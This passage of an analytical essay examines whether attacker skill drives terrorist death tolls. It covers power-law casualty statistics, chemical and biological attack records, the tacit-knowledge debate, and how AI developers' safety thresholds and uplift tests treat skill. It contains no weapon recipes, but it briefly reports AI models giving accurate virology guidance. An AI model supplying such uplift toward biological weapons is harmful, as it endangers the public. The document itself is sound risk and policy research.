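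*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) used a later version of the database, with 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. Clauset and Woodard estimated α at 2.4 ± 0.1 for the 994 attacks that killed at least ten people.

The exponent also determines how concentrated the deaths are. If α is above 2, the deadliest fraction q of the attacks causes this share of the deaths:

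share of deaths = q^((α − 2) ÷ (α − 1))

With an α of 2.38, the deadliest 1 per cent of attacks above x_min (q = 0.01) cause 28 per cent of the deaths from those attacks, or between 22 and 39 per cent given the margin of error on α. Among all deadly attacks, the deadliest 1 per cent each kill about 44 people or more. The average across all 9,101 attacks was 4.35 deaths, so the fitted curve implies that this 1 per cent causes about 37 per cent of all deaths.

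If α is 2 or lower, the formula doesn't apply because the mean is infinite. Clauset and Woodard estimated α at 1.93 for international attacks, in which attacker and target come from different countries. An attack can't kill more people than exist, so the power law must stop holding at some death toll, but perhaps only one far beyond any attack on record. The average of past international attacks is therefore a poor guide to future ones.

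### How certain is the shape of the tail?

Later work has found similar patterns at smaller scales. *Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism* (2019) reports power laws for deaths per attack in individual cities, and *Spatio-temporal extreme event modeling of terror insurgencies* (2021) reports heavy tails in the countries with the most casualties. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) fits power laws to two recent wars but cautions that the casualty data are far from accurate.

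Clauset and Woodard also tried the log-normal and the stretched exponential, which both eventually fall faster than a power law, and could not tell which of the three curves best fit attacks with more than ten deaths. When they used the Global Terrorism Database, which defines terrorism more broadly, α rose to 2.91 ± 0.22 for attacks with at least 39 deaths. With that exponent, the deadliest 1 per cent of attacks in the tail cause only 11 per cent of the tail's deaths.

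The choice of curve matters most for the very largest attacks. Clauset and Woodard estimated how likely the period was to include an attack at least as deadly as the one that killed 2,749 people. With α at 2.4, an attack that kills at least ten people has a probability of about 0.0004 of killing at least 2,749, so 994 such attacks give a 32 per cent chance of at least one that large. Their fuller estimates ranged from 11 per cent with the log-normal to 35 per cent with the most flexible power law, and they concluded that the attack was not a statistical outlier.

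These estimates treat each attack as an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. Jeff Gill (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, objected that terrorism differs too much between eras and regions to be treated this way, and that no single curve would fit all the datasets he plotted. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in another discussion of the same paper, tested the method on simulated attacks, for which they knew the true probability of a catastrophic attack. In two of their six set-ups, intervals that should have contained that probability 90 per cent of the time did so only 64 and 71 per cent of the time. In their rejoinder (2013), Clauset and Woodard agreed that accurate estimates are difficult to make.

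### How many attacks would a study need?

Suppose skill doubles every death toll. For an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result, a researcher comparing means needs roughly this many attacks in each group:

n ≈ 7.85 × (s₁² + s₂²) ÷ d²

The two groups' standard deviations are s₁ and s₂, and d is the difference between their means. In Clauset and colleagues' data, the mean was 4.35 deaths and the standard deviation was 31.6. If these figures describe unskilled attackers, doubling both gives skilled attackers a mean of 8.7 and a standard deviation of 63.2. The table compares the result with two less extreme cases.

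| Distribution of deaths | Mean, unskilled | Standard deviation, unskilled | Attacks needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin-tailed (geometric) | 4.35 | 3.8 | about 30 |
| Worldwide data without the deadliest attack | 4.05 | 13.0 | about 410 |
| Worldwide data | 4.35 | 31.6 | about 2,070 |

One attack out of 9,101 makes the required sample five times as large. Even 2,070 may be too few. When α is below 3, the variance of a power law is infinite, so the standard deviation tends to keep growing as researchers collect more attacks. (Clauset and Woodard's article gives the threshold as 2, but that is where the mean becomes infinite.)

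Comparing the logarithms of death tolls keeps one huge attack from dominating the comparison. If skill doubles every death toll and α is 2.4 in both groups, about 17 attacks in each group are enough to detect the difference. But skill might barely change the death toll of most attacks and greatly change that of a few. In the next example, every attack kills at least ten people and α is slightly lower for skilled attackers.

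| | Less skilled (α = 2.4) | More skilled (α ≈ 2.17) |
|---|---|---|
| Median deaths | 16 | 18 |
| Share that kill at least 100 | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| Share that kill at least 1,000 | 0.16% | 0.46% |
| Mean deaths | 35 | 70 |

The mean doubles while the median hardly changes. Detecting this difference in exponents would take about 480 attacks in each group, all with at least ten deaths. Clauset and Woodard's database contains 994 such attacks worldwide over 40 years. That would be just enough if skilled attackers had carried out half of them and someone had recorded each attacker's skill.

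The studies of skill are much smaller. Hegghammer's covered 24 executed plots, START's covered 38 harmful plots involving people with military backgrounds, and Benmelech and Berrebi's included 24 educated bombers who did not fail. Death tolls probably vary less in shootings by one person than in terrorism worldwide, so the mass shooting studies would need fewer cases than studies of worldwide terrorism. Only Clauset and Gleditsch's study, with about 3,000 deadly attacks, came close to the size needed, but it measured the experience of organisations, not of individual attackers.

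### Should researchers remove the largest attacks?

Many researchers leave out extreme cases, as Leduc did with three attacks and Blair and colleagues did with six. The Cato Institute's *Politically Motivated Killers* (2026) counts 3,577 people killed by terrorists on US soil from 1975 to 2025, and two attacks, in 1995 and 2001, caused 88 per cent of those deaths. Its preferred analysis excludes both because including them on a chart makes every other attack almost invisible.

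Excluding the two attacks changes each group's share of the deaths as well as the total. Islamists account for 87 per cent of all the deaths, 23 per cent if the 2001 attack is excluded, and 32 per cent if both are. A ranking of the deadliest attackers can therefore depend on whether those two attacks are counted.

Cato chose the two with a formal rule that excludes an attack when the logarithm of its death toll is too far from the median. The cutoff is designed for bell-shaped data, where it would exclude almost nothing. If every attack came from the same power law, with an α of 2.4, the rule would still discard about 4 per cent of the attacks and 40 per cent of the deaths.

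Removing a case can also make skill look more important. Palombi and Gomis (2016), in *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, counted 195 deaths from attacks by lone actors in 30 European countries between 2000 and 2014. One man killed 77 of them, and without him the mean falls from 1.99 deaths per plot to 1.22. People with some military training were 19 per cent of the perpetrators and caused 29 per cent of the deaths, so on average they each killed about 1.7 times as many people as perpetrators without military training. The man who killed 77 had none, and leaving him out raises that ratio to nearly four. Palombi and Gomis concluded that their data could neither establish nor rule out an advantage from training. They credited the man who killed 77 with organisation, discipline and patience, which may be relevant skills that a record of military service would miss.

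A better reason for removing the largest attacks is that they may have different causes, in which case including them would mislead anyone studying ordinary ones. Clauset and colleagues disagree, arguing that one curve describes both small and large attacks, so there is no reason to expect the large ones to need a separate explanation. But several different processes can together produce one smooth curve. Clauset and Woodard suggest that a slight bend in the tail may come from combining different types of attack. According to *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009), the power law still holds after controlling for weapon type and economic development, but not after controlling for region or tactic.

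Extreme cases matter most when estimating catastrophic risk, but models built around typical attacks can miss them completely. Clauset and colleagues took a regression that other researchers had used to predict how many attacks a country suffers, and refitted it to predict deaths per attack. Its highest prediction was under ten deaths, while the deadliest actual attack killed 2,749 people.

A study can therefore find that skill has no effect on typical attacks even if skill makes very large attacks much more likely. On the 2007 curve, only about 0.3 per cent of deadly attacks kill 100 or more people, but they cause about 27 per cent of the deaths. Suppose a researcher studies 100 deadly attacks by skilled people and finds none that large. The true rate among skilled attackers could still be 3 per cent, because at that rate about one in 20 samples of 100 attacks would contain none. Attacks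 of that size kill about 360 people on average, so a rate of 3 per cent would raise the mean from 4.35 deaths per attack to about 14. The researcher would also expect to find none if skill had no effect, so the sample is not evidence that skill makes very large attacks more likely.

Skill could make a catastrophe more likely without changing the distribution of deaths per attack, by leading to more attacks. Clauset and Woodard forecast the chance of at least one attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 somewhere in the world between 2012 and 2021. The chance was 4 to 12 per cent with 400 deadly attacks a year and 19 to 46 per cent with 2,000, depending on the curve fitted to the data.

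### Lone attackers and organised groups

If only organisations can carry out the largest attacks, making one person more knowledgeable would do little to make such attacks more likely. Several studies have compared lone attackers with groups, but they mostly compare averages rather than the largest attacks.

Ramón Spaaij, who studies lone-actor terrorism, found that lone attackers killed an average of 0.62 people per attack, compared with about 1.6 in a broader set of attacks. Sources disagree about what that set includes. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) gives 1.6 as the average for groups, while War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign affairs, gives it as the average for all terrorist attacks in the countries Spaaij studied. War on the Rocks adds that the average for lone attackers would still have been lower if it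 had included the European attack that killed 77 people.

Phillips (2015), in *Deadlier in the U.S.?*, combined Spaaij's lone attackers with attacks by groups in 15 developed countries between 1970 and 2010, so the two comparisons overlap. According to his summary in Good Authority's *Are lone wolves or terrorist groups more deadly?* (2016), the average group attack killed almost one person and the average lone attack about half as many. In the United States, however, lone attacks killed more people on average than group attacks. Phillips attributes this to strong American counterterrorism, which makes organised attacks harder. Schuurman and Carthy (2023), in *Who Commits Terrorism Alone?*, also conclude from the literature that whether lone attackers or groups are deadlier depends on the country.

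Turner, Chermak and Freilich (2023), in *An Empirical Examination on the Severity of Lone-Actor Terrorist Attacks*, compared 230 attacks by American extremists that each killed at least one person. After adjusting for other factors, they found that members of groups caused just over 0.6 deaths for every death caused by a lone attacker. They repeated the analysis without the 1995 attack, without the 2001 attack and without both. Lone attackers remained slightly deadlier each time, though most of the differences were marginal.

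Groups look less deadly even when the 2001 attack is included, which is odd. A likely reason is that the researchers adjusted for the number of attackers, which is one of the main things an organisation provides. Their result is closer to a comparison between lone attackers and groups of the same size than to a measure of what organisations can do.

The largest attacks give mixed evidence on whether killing many people requires an organisation. In Cato's data, 19 people with a large organisation behind them carried out the 2001 attack, which killed 2,979 people. But three people were responsible for the 1995 attack, which killed 168. A very small group can therefore carry out one of the large attacks that together cause more than a quarter of all deaths, although none of these studies includes a lone attacker or a tiny group that killed thousands.

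One theory of the power law does centre on organisation. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* describes cells that merge and break apart, with larger clusters carrying out deadlier attacks. It predicts an α of 2.5, close to the 2.4 in the data. But many other processes produce power laws, and Clauset and Gleditsch found that large attacks were as likely to come from small organisations as from large ones.

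Organisations also have more chances to produce an extreme attack. Schuurman and colleagues note that groups commit the vast majority of terrorist violence. With an α of 2.4, if there are ten times as many attacks, the deadliest will typically kill about five times as many people. Groups would therefore probably have committed the deadliest attack even if a lone attacker were just as capable of one.

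## Chemical and biological attempts, where expertise is scarce

Most of the attackers in the studies so far could get a gun or a bomb to work, so skill could only improve on what an untrained person could already do. Some chemical and biological weapons are so hard to make that almost nobody outside a government has succeeded. With these weapons, skill may determine whether an attack happens at all.

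If trained people succeeded in 60 per cent of their attempts with an ordinary weapon and untrained people in 50 per cent, training would raise the success rate by a fifth. With a much harder weapon, the rates might be 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent, a hundredfold difference. Even a perfect measurement of training's effect with the ordinary weapon would not show its effect with the harder one.

Skill could also affect every factor in the chain from attempts to deaths. People who know they can't make a weapon may never try, which lowers A. Others give up or get arrested while still learning, which lowers p. Still others release a material that turns out to be harmless, which lowers L. If only experts ever kill anyone, a database of fatal attacks will contain no unskilled attackers to compare them with.

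### Records of attempts

Researchers therefore need records of failures as well as attacks. START built the *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database* for this purpose. It covers ideologically motivated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots". Binder and Ackerman (2021) introduced it in *Pick Your POICN*, with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. They complained that most earlier scholarship relied on theorising or on a handful of prominent cases.

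POICN's successor lists 593 events up to 2024 (Binder 2025, *Foundational Datasets*). Of these, 284 (48 per cent) were attacks or attempted attacks, whereas 23 per cent of the jihadist plots in Hegghammer's data became attacks. The higher figure doesn't mean that these weapons are easy to use, because at least 43 per cent of the attacks took place during active insurgencies, where police have less chance to intervene, and plots abandoned early rarely reach the public sources that START relies on.

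Binder counts 65 of the 284 attacks, or 23 per cent, that are known to have caused deaths through the chemical, biological or radiological material itself, although the figure printed in the report is 31.3 per cent. At least 546 people died, or about 1.9 per attack and 0.9 per event, and the number of deaths is unknown for 28 attacks. Only 28 attacks used a biological agent, and since 2011 every biological attack has used a toxin rather than a living organism.

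The events are also not all independent of one another. For example, one group in China accounts for 22 of them in a single year.

START also keeps a database of 541 people who used or tried to use such materials, for ideological or criminal reasons. Binder concludes from START's data that these people generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. The figures on education are only weak evidence against this conclusion. Of the 148 people whose education is known, 105 (71 per cent) had at least some university education, but if none of the other 393 did, the share of all 541 is only 19 per cent. The true share is probably well below 71 per cent, because reporters are probably more likely to mention a degree than the lack of one. A degree may also have nothing to do with the weapon.

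Twelve people in this database each killed at least five others, 203 in total. All 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education, so advanced education is not necessary for killing several people with a chemical or biological material. But these cases are weak evidence about weapons that an attacker would have to develop, since a poisoner may use something that already exists. Binder adds that some criminal cases had many casualties because of the attacker's ignorance or indifference, so a lack of skill can increase the number of casualties. Sophisticated biological work was extremely rare and limited to crimes involving insiders, who have access as well as skill.

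People who can't make one weapon may turn to another. Plotters are known to have abandoned 32 plots, and 12 of these led to a later plot with conventional weapons. A shortage of expertise therefore saves fewer lives than the number of abandoned plots would suggest.

Ideologically motivated chemical and biological events have generally declined since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. If a lack of expertise were the main limit on attempts, we might expect them to increase as more people trained in biology, and the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 new PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* The decline is only weak evidence against the importance of expertise, because most of the attackers in START's data never tried anything that needed a PhD.

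### Aum Shinrikyo and the 2001 anthrax letters

Two cases dominate the debate about expertise. Bleek, in a *CNS Issue Brief*, describes them as the only two known non-state efforts of their kind. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls one of them, the Aum case, a key data point for assessing bioterrorism risks because there are so few others.

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult that began as Shoko Asahara's yoga school. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is the fullest account of the cult's weapons work. It draws on interviews and correspondence with former cult leaders. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the project, and one of the researchers was Marc Sageman, whose count of jihadist plots Hegghammer cited.

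The cult Aum Shinrikyo ran chemical and biological programmes. Its chemical attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The chemist who led that work had a master's degree in organic chemistry. The biological programme killed nobody, although it lasted six years and cost about $10 million, by the estimate of Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University. Its lead scientist was a trained biologist, but he lacked the specialism the work required.

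The cult's management also caused problems. Senior leaders took part in the daily work and exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. The Japanese police were "remarkably lax", but their occasional actions still led the group to shelve its programmes several times. Bleek concludes that the cult kept going despite repeated setbacks.

In 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American media outlets and the US Senate, killing five people. Olvera calls this the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*. Investigators attributed it to Bruce Ivins, a biologist who worked for the US Defense Department. He died in 2008, before any court tested the evidence against him.

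If the attribution is right, Ivins's career had given him most of the preparation he needed for the attack. His employer had already paid for his training and laboratory, so the cost of the attack itself isn't comparable with Aum's $10 million. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, point out that security policy focuses on keeping outsiders away from materials and research, which would not have stopped someone in his position. He had even undergone a personnel evaluation.

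These two cases account for 25 deaths, less than 5 per cent of the 546 in START's data. Most of the recorded deaths came from attacks that are seldom discussed in the argument about expertise.

### The case for tacit knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel applied the idea to weapons after studying the American and Soviet biological programmes. They argued that governments focus too much on materials and publications and too little on whether anyone can use them.

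*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) describes three kinds of tacit knowledge, using a classification that James Revill and Catherine Jefferson adapted from the sociologist Harry Collins. "Weak" tacit knowledge could be written down, though nobody has managed or bothered to do so, and it is the only kind that instructions can supply. Somatic knowledge is what a person's body can do after long practice, often alongside someone more experienced. Collective knowledge develops when experts from different fields work together, and no single member of the team has all of it.

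In Ouagrham-Gormley's best example, a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan received detailed protocols and samples from the Russian institute that had designed a weapon, but its staff couldn't produce the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took three more years. The plant had state funding, trained staff and documents written for the purpose, so documents should have been enough there if they ever are.

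State programmes also show that money guarantees little. In her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley estimates that the Soviet programme cost $35 billion over 60 years and the American one $700 million over 27, and that both achieved less than those sums suggest. Iraq and South Africa spent tens of millions of dollars with worse results. She attributes much of this to how the programmes were organised. Scientists need to talk, visit each other and stay in their jobs for years, but a secret programme separates people and moves them around. Kenney likewise argued that militants who hide can't practise. When a team breaks up, a secret programme also loses the knowledge its members shared.

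Biological work can be difficult even in peaceful research, where nobody has to hide. Jefferson and colleagues looked at studies of iGEM, a competition in which students build biological systems. The teams had plenty of guidance from senior academics but still had many failed experiments. One student gave up laboratory work after a few weeks because there wasn't enough time to learn the basics and then apply them. Members who already had biological training did most of the laboratory work. However, students with one short project are a poor guide to what a determined person could learn in several years.

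Revill and Jefferson accept this argument but grant that information technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. Danzig's team suggested that biology needs more tacit knowledge than chemistry, which would help explain Aum's record. Marris and colleagues object that Polanyi thought tacit knowledge applied to all science, and that Collins had found it even in the use of bread machines. The two positions are compatible, because a task can need some tacit knowledge without needing so much that a trained person would fail.

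### RAND's challenge

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 paper for RAND, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that safety assessments of AI underestimate the danger because they wrongly assume that tacit knowledge is a barrier. In their view, what others call tacit knowledge breaks down into separate abilities, which they call "elements of success", and an AI model can describe these in words.

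Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is the Norwegian extremist who killed 77 people in 2011, whose discipline and patience Palombi and Gomis had noted. He had no formal scientific training, but he made explosives using information he found online, solved problems as they arose and kept detailed notes. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their paper, reports that they consider his work more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses.

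Brent and McKelvey also questioned three AI models released in 2024 about a virology procedure that they treat as a test case for making pathogens, and judged the guidance accurate. Current models are much more capable, so the case that AI can supply accurate written guidance is now stronger. The test did not measure what a novice could do with that guidance, but laboratory trials have since begun to do so.

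Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, answers this argument without naming the RAND paper. She accepts that some tacit knowledge can be put into words, but says that analysts have treated this part as if it were the whole. A novice can't tell when an AI system's instructions are wrong. Even correct instructions have to be adapted to a particular laboratory, and reading them doesn't give a novice the manual skill to carry them out. She also objects that assessments stop at making a biological agent, although a weapon requires several further stages, each with different expertise. In her account, people have predicted since the 1980s that each new technology would remove the need for skill, and none has done so.

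Part of this dispute is about definitions. The RAND paper treats knowledge as no longer tacit once someone has put it into words. On that definition, better instructions automatically lower the barrier, whether or not anyone finds the work easier. Ouagrham-Gormley's broader definition avoids this problem, but it lets an analyst explain any failure by saying that some unspoken knowledge must have been missing.

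The historical evidence on each side is also selective. Brent and McKelvey chose a man who succeeded. His case shows that an untrained person can sometimes master difficult chemistry, but not how often, because anyone who tried something similar and gave up would have left little trace. It also doesn't show that he could have mastered biology. Ouagrham-Gormley's Soviet example concerns production for an army, and a lone attacker might settle for far less. Earlier technologies didn't remove the need for skill, which is some reason to doubt that AI will, but they couldn't answer a user's questions.

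More recent work mostly supports a middle position. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that tacit knowledge and physical execution remain substantial barriers. It expects AI to give lone attackers mainly information and troubleshooting help, while organised groups can do more with the same information because they pool skills and facilities. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that war gives people practical know-how that openly available AI systems can't. But their main evidence is about drones, and they acknowledge that the attacks in their example had already increased before the training was reported.

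### What a handful of cases can show

If expertise is necessary, untrained people will always fail. No known case contradicts this for sophisticated biological weapons, but there have been very few tests. Suppose, to favour the claim, that untrained people carried out 27 of the 28 biological attacks in START's data and that all 27 failed to kill anyone. If untrained people had a 10 per cent chance of success each time, 27 failures in a row would still happen about one time in 17. A 10 per cent success rate would be alarming if AI encouraged thousands of people to try. The actual evidence is weaker than in this example, because several attempts came from the same groups and many didn't involve a sophisticated weapon.

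The record is much clearer that credentials and money are not sufficient, since one failure is enough to show this, and Aum's biological programme failed despite trained scientists, $10 million and six years. It is harder to say why it failed, because the wrong specialism, dishonest reporting, secrecy and the police could each have been enough to stop it. Comparing it with the cult's chemical programme helps a little. Asahara's leadership and the threat from the police affected both programmes, but only the chemical one killed people, so these problems can't fully explain the difference. A closer match between the scientists' training and the task could explain it, but so could a difference in how hard the two tasks were.

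The anthrax letters are a possible counterexample to the claim that making a weapon takes a team. If Ivins acted alone, one person with the right experience could carry out a fatal biological attack. But he had worked for years with colleagues in a well-equipped laboratory, so he may have relied on knowledge he gained from them. His job also gave him both skill and access to materials, so we can't tell from his case how much each mattered.

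Skill is also not enough without a motive. Transformer quotes Steph Batalis, a Georgetown University researcher, as saying that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate" into wanting to use such a weapon. Biosecurity professionals told Olvera in interviews that biological weapons are rare partly because they are hard to control and suit almost nobody's aims. If they are right, many capable people have had no reason to attack.

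The strength of this explanation depends on how many capable people there are. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the resources to misuse the genome of a virus, and got very different answers. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities, and perhaps up to three times as many with the private sector included. (Sharkey's percentages give a slightly lower figure for universities, 5,000 to 7,500.) Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, estimated 40 to 70 in total.

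Montague started with 400,000 to 700,000 people who work in biology. He assumed that one in ten has the necessary knowledge, that one in ten laboratories has the right equipment, and that one person in a hundred could work unsupervised for long enough. Only the first assumption concerns skill. If AI gave everyone in the group the necessary knowledge, the number of capable people would rise tenfold, to between 400 and 700, but the limits on equipment and unsupervised time would still exclude 999 in every 1,000. This estimate assumes that the three limits are independent and that AI helps only with knowledge. It also leaves out people who have never worked in biology.

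The two estimates lead to very different conclusions from the same absence of attacks. Suppose the number of capable people has stayed constant for 25 years and none of them has carried out such an attack. By the usual statistical rule, the yearly rate per person is at most three divided by the number of person-years, with 95 per cent confidence. The last column applies that maximum rate to a million newly capable people.

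| Estimate | Capable people (midpoint) | Person-years over 25 years | Highest plausible rate per person per year | Highest plausible attacks per year from a million more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey, universities only | 8,000 | 200,000 | 1 in 67,000 | 15 |
| Montague | 55 | 1,375 | 1 in 460 | about 2,200 |

These are upper limits, and the true rates could be close to zero. If Sharkey is right, thousands of people could have attacked and didn't, which is good evidence that few of them wanted to. If Montague is right, so few people have been capable that the lack of attacks is almost no evidence of how many others would attack if they could. Both calculations assume that newly capable people would be as peaceful as professional scientists, who have spent years working under supervision and have careers to lose.

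## How AI threat models treat the attacker's skill

Nobody knows how many of the people AI makes capable of an attack would want to carry one out, so AI developers focus on who would become capable. Each of the largest developers publishes a safety framework, a policy that sets out when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. For chemical and biological weapons, that threshold depends on what kind of person the model could help, and how much.

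### Whom the companies expect their models to help

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain known weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results.

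The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. The attacker is a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model reaches CB-2 if the team could use it instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. Many threat models imply that knowledge is the binding constraint, but Anthropic explicitly calls this scarce expertise "currently the primary barrier" to developing such weapons.

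A CB-1 model would mainly raise the number of attempts (A) and the share of them that get as far as an attack (p). A CB-2 model could also raise the number of deaths per attack (L), since a new weapon might kill more people than any existing one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar pair of levels, and OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach. A model is rated High if it gives "novice" actors meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which is more training than the word usually suggests and roughly matches the person in CB-1. A model is rated Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could do the laboratory work without a human.

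Google DeepMind classifies attackers by their resources instead of their training. Its framework, as quoted in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, covers actors with up to "medium" resources and measures AI help against a baseline. Resources and skill often go together because money can hire experts, but the two approaches would classify a poor graduate or a rich amateur differently.

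None of these thresholds is mainly about governments, which can usually hire the experts they need. But at its threshold for AI that automates research, Anthropic recommends that developers show that even users backed by "top-tier states" would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that states may gain less from AI in relative terms, but that even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms because they have the specialists and laboratories to use it.

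The companies also choose different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic, for CB-2, compares it with the best AI models of 2023. Meta's baseline, as quoted in the threshold exceedance paper, includes "existing AI". A baseline that is updated as AI improves can hide a large cumulative change. If five successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by nine percentage points, and the threshold is a rise of ten, none reaches it, although together they add 45 points. Fixed baselines like OpenAI's and Anthropic's avoid this problem, but they become harder to test against as the old tools disappear.

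### Where Anthropic placed its models in 2026

Anthropic judges that its recent flagship models have all reached CB-1 and that none has reached CB-2. It described the judgment about CB-2 as "much less clear" for Claude Mythos 5 than for previous models. It also said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers.

CB-2, the threshold written for skilled teams, requires the model to replace the specialist. A model could make a skilled team much more productive, and so considerably more dangerous, without crossing that threshold if the team still needed a specialist.

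Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, again placed the model at CB-1 and below CB-2, with some uncertainty. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion. Opus 5.5's test results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and it shared several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for the earlier model. Anthropic still released Opus 5.5 with expanded biological safeguards rather than waiting for CB-2 to add them.

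In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in capability in advance.

In May, Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", so judgments from before and after the revision may not be comparable.

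Skill also affects who gets access to less restricted models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos. People with the most relevant training are therefore the most likely to get the less restricted version.

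This is reasonable if the main danger comes from people who lack skill, and researchers do need the tools. But if investigators were right about the 2001 anthrax letters, the attacker was the kind of person who would work for an approved organisation. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* says more generally that insiders can get around verification and monitoring. In September 2026, CBS News reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development (*Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*).

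### Leaving out the unskilled and the skilled

A company testing whether its model has reached something like CB-1 has to choose participants. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, gives the most explicit criteria, setting a minimum and a maximum level of training. For chemical and biological weapons, participants must have completed at least one relevant college-level course but must not have a relevant undergraduate degree or equivalent experience. For nuclear weapons there is no minimum, because ordinary courses teach little that is relevant.

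The researchers exclude people below the minimum for two reasons. They say such people could not act on a model's instructions, and would face so many obstacles at every stage that success is implausible even with a very capable model. Both reasons are predictions about how much AI helps, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The researchers could have checked these predictions by including a group of untrained people.

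It would also have made the test more relevant to past attackers. START's database covers people who used or tried to use chemical and biological materials, and many of them may never have attended university, let alone taken a relevant course. But most of them used simple methods, so they may not resemble people who would attempt the harder attacks in the test, which all aim to cause 100 or more casualties or to obtain nuclear material.

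The reasons for excluding skilled people are weaker. The researchers argue that people with medium or high skill already know enough to plan or carry out an attack, so including them would mix up existing ability with help from AI and inflate the measured effect. In a randomised comparison, however, experts would be spread across the groups with and without AI, so their prior knowledge would raise the scores of both groups without inflating the effect. If experts gained nothing from AI, including them would lower the average effect.

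A degree doesn't mean that an attacker already knows enough. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme had a trained biologist and still failed. CB-2 exists because Anthropic thinks even a team with recent PhDs would lack essential expertise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that experts in neighbouring fields will use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the field itself will gain mostly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

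The researchers also argue that experts are irrelevant to the policy question, because most safety frameworks test whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat. That is a good reason to exclude experts when testing for CB-1 or OpenAI's High level. It doesn't apply to CB-2 or Critical, so a developer would need a different study for those.

### Where help makes the most difference

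The framework excludes both ends, which amounts to assuming that AI matters most for people in the middle. One reason to expect this is that someone with almost no chance of success may still have almost none after a lot of help, while someone who would nearly always succeed has little left to gain.

In this invented example, AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by five.

| Training | Easier weapon, without AI | With AI | Gain in points | Harder weapon, without AI | With AI | Gain in points |
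|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.04 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01 |
| One course | 1% | 5% | 4 | 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.2 |
| Degree | 20% | 56% | 36 | 1% | 6% | 5 |
| Doctorate | 80% | 95% | 15 | 17% | 50% | 33 |

People with a degree gain most from AI with the easier weapon, and people with a doctorate gain most with the harder one, so which skill level counts as the "middle" depends on how hard the task is. This would justify Anthropic's use of different attackers for known and new weapons. It also means that a test may miss the people AI helps most if it moves to harder weapons but keeps the same range of training among its participants.

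The number of people in each group also matters. With the easier weapon, a thousand attempts by people who had taken one course would produce about 38 extra successes, while ten attempts by people with degrees would produce fewer than four. A developer could reasonably worry more about the less skilled group, even though each member gains less.

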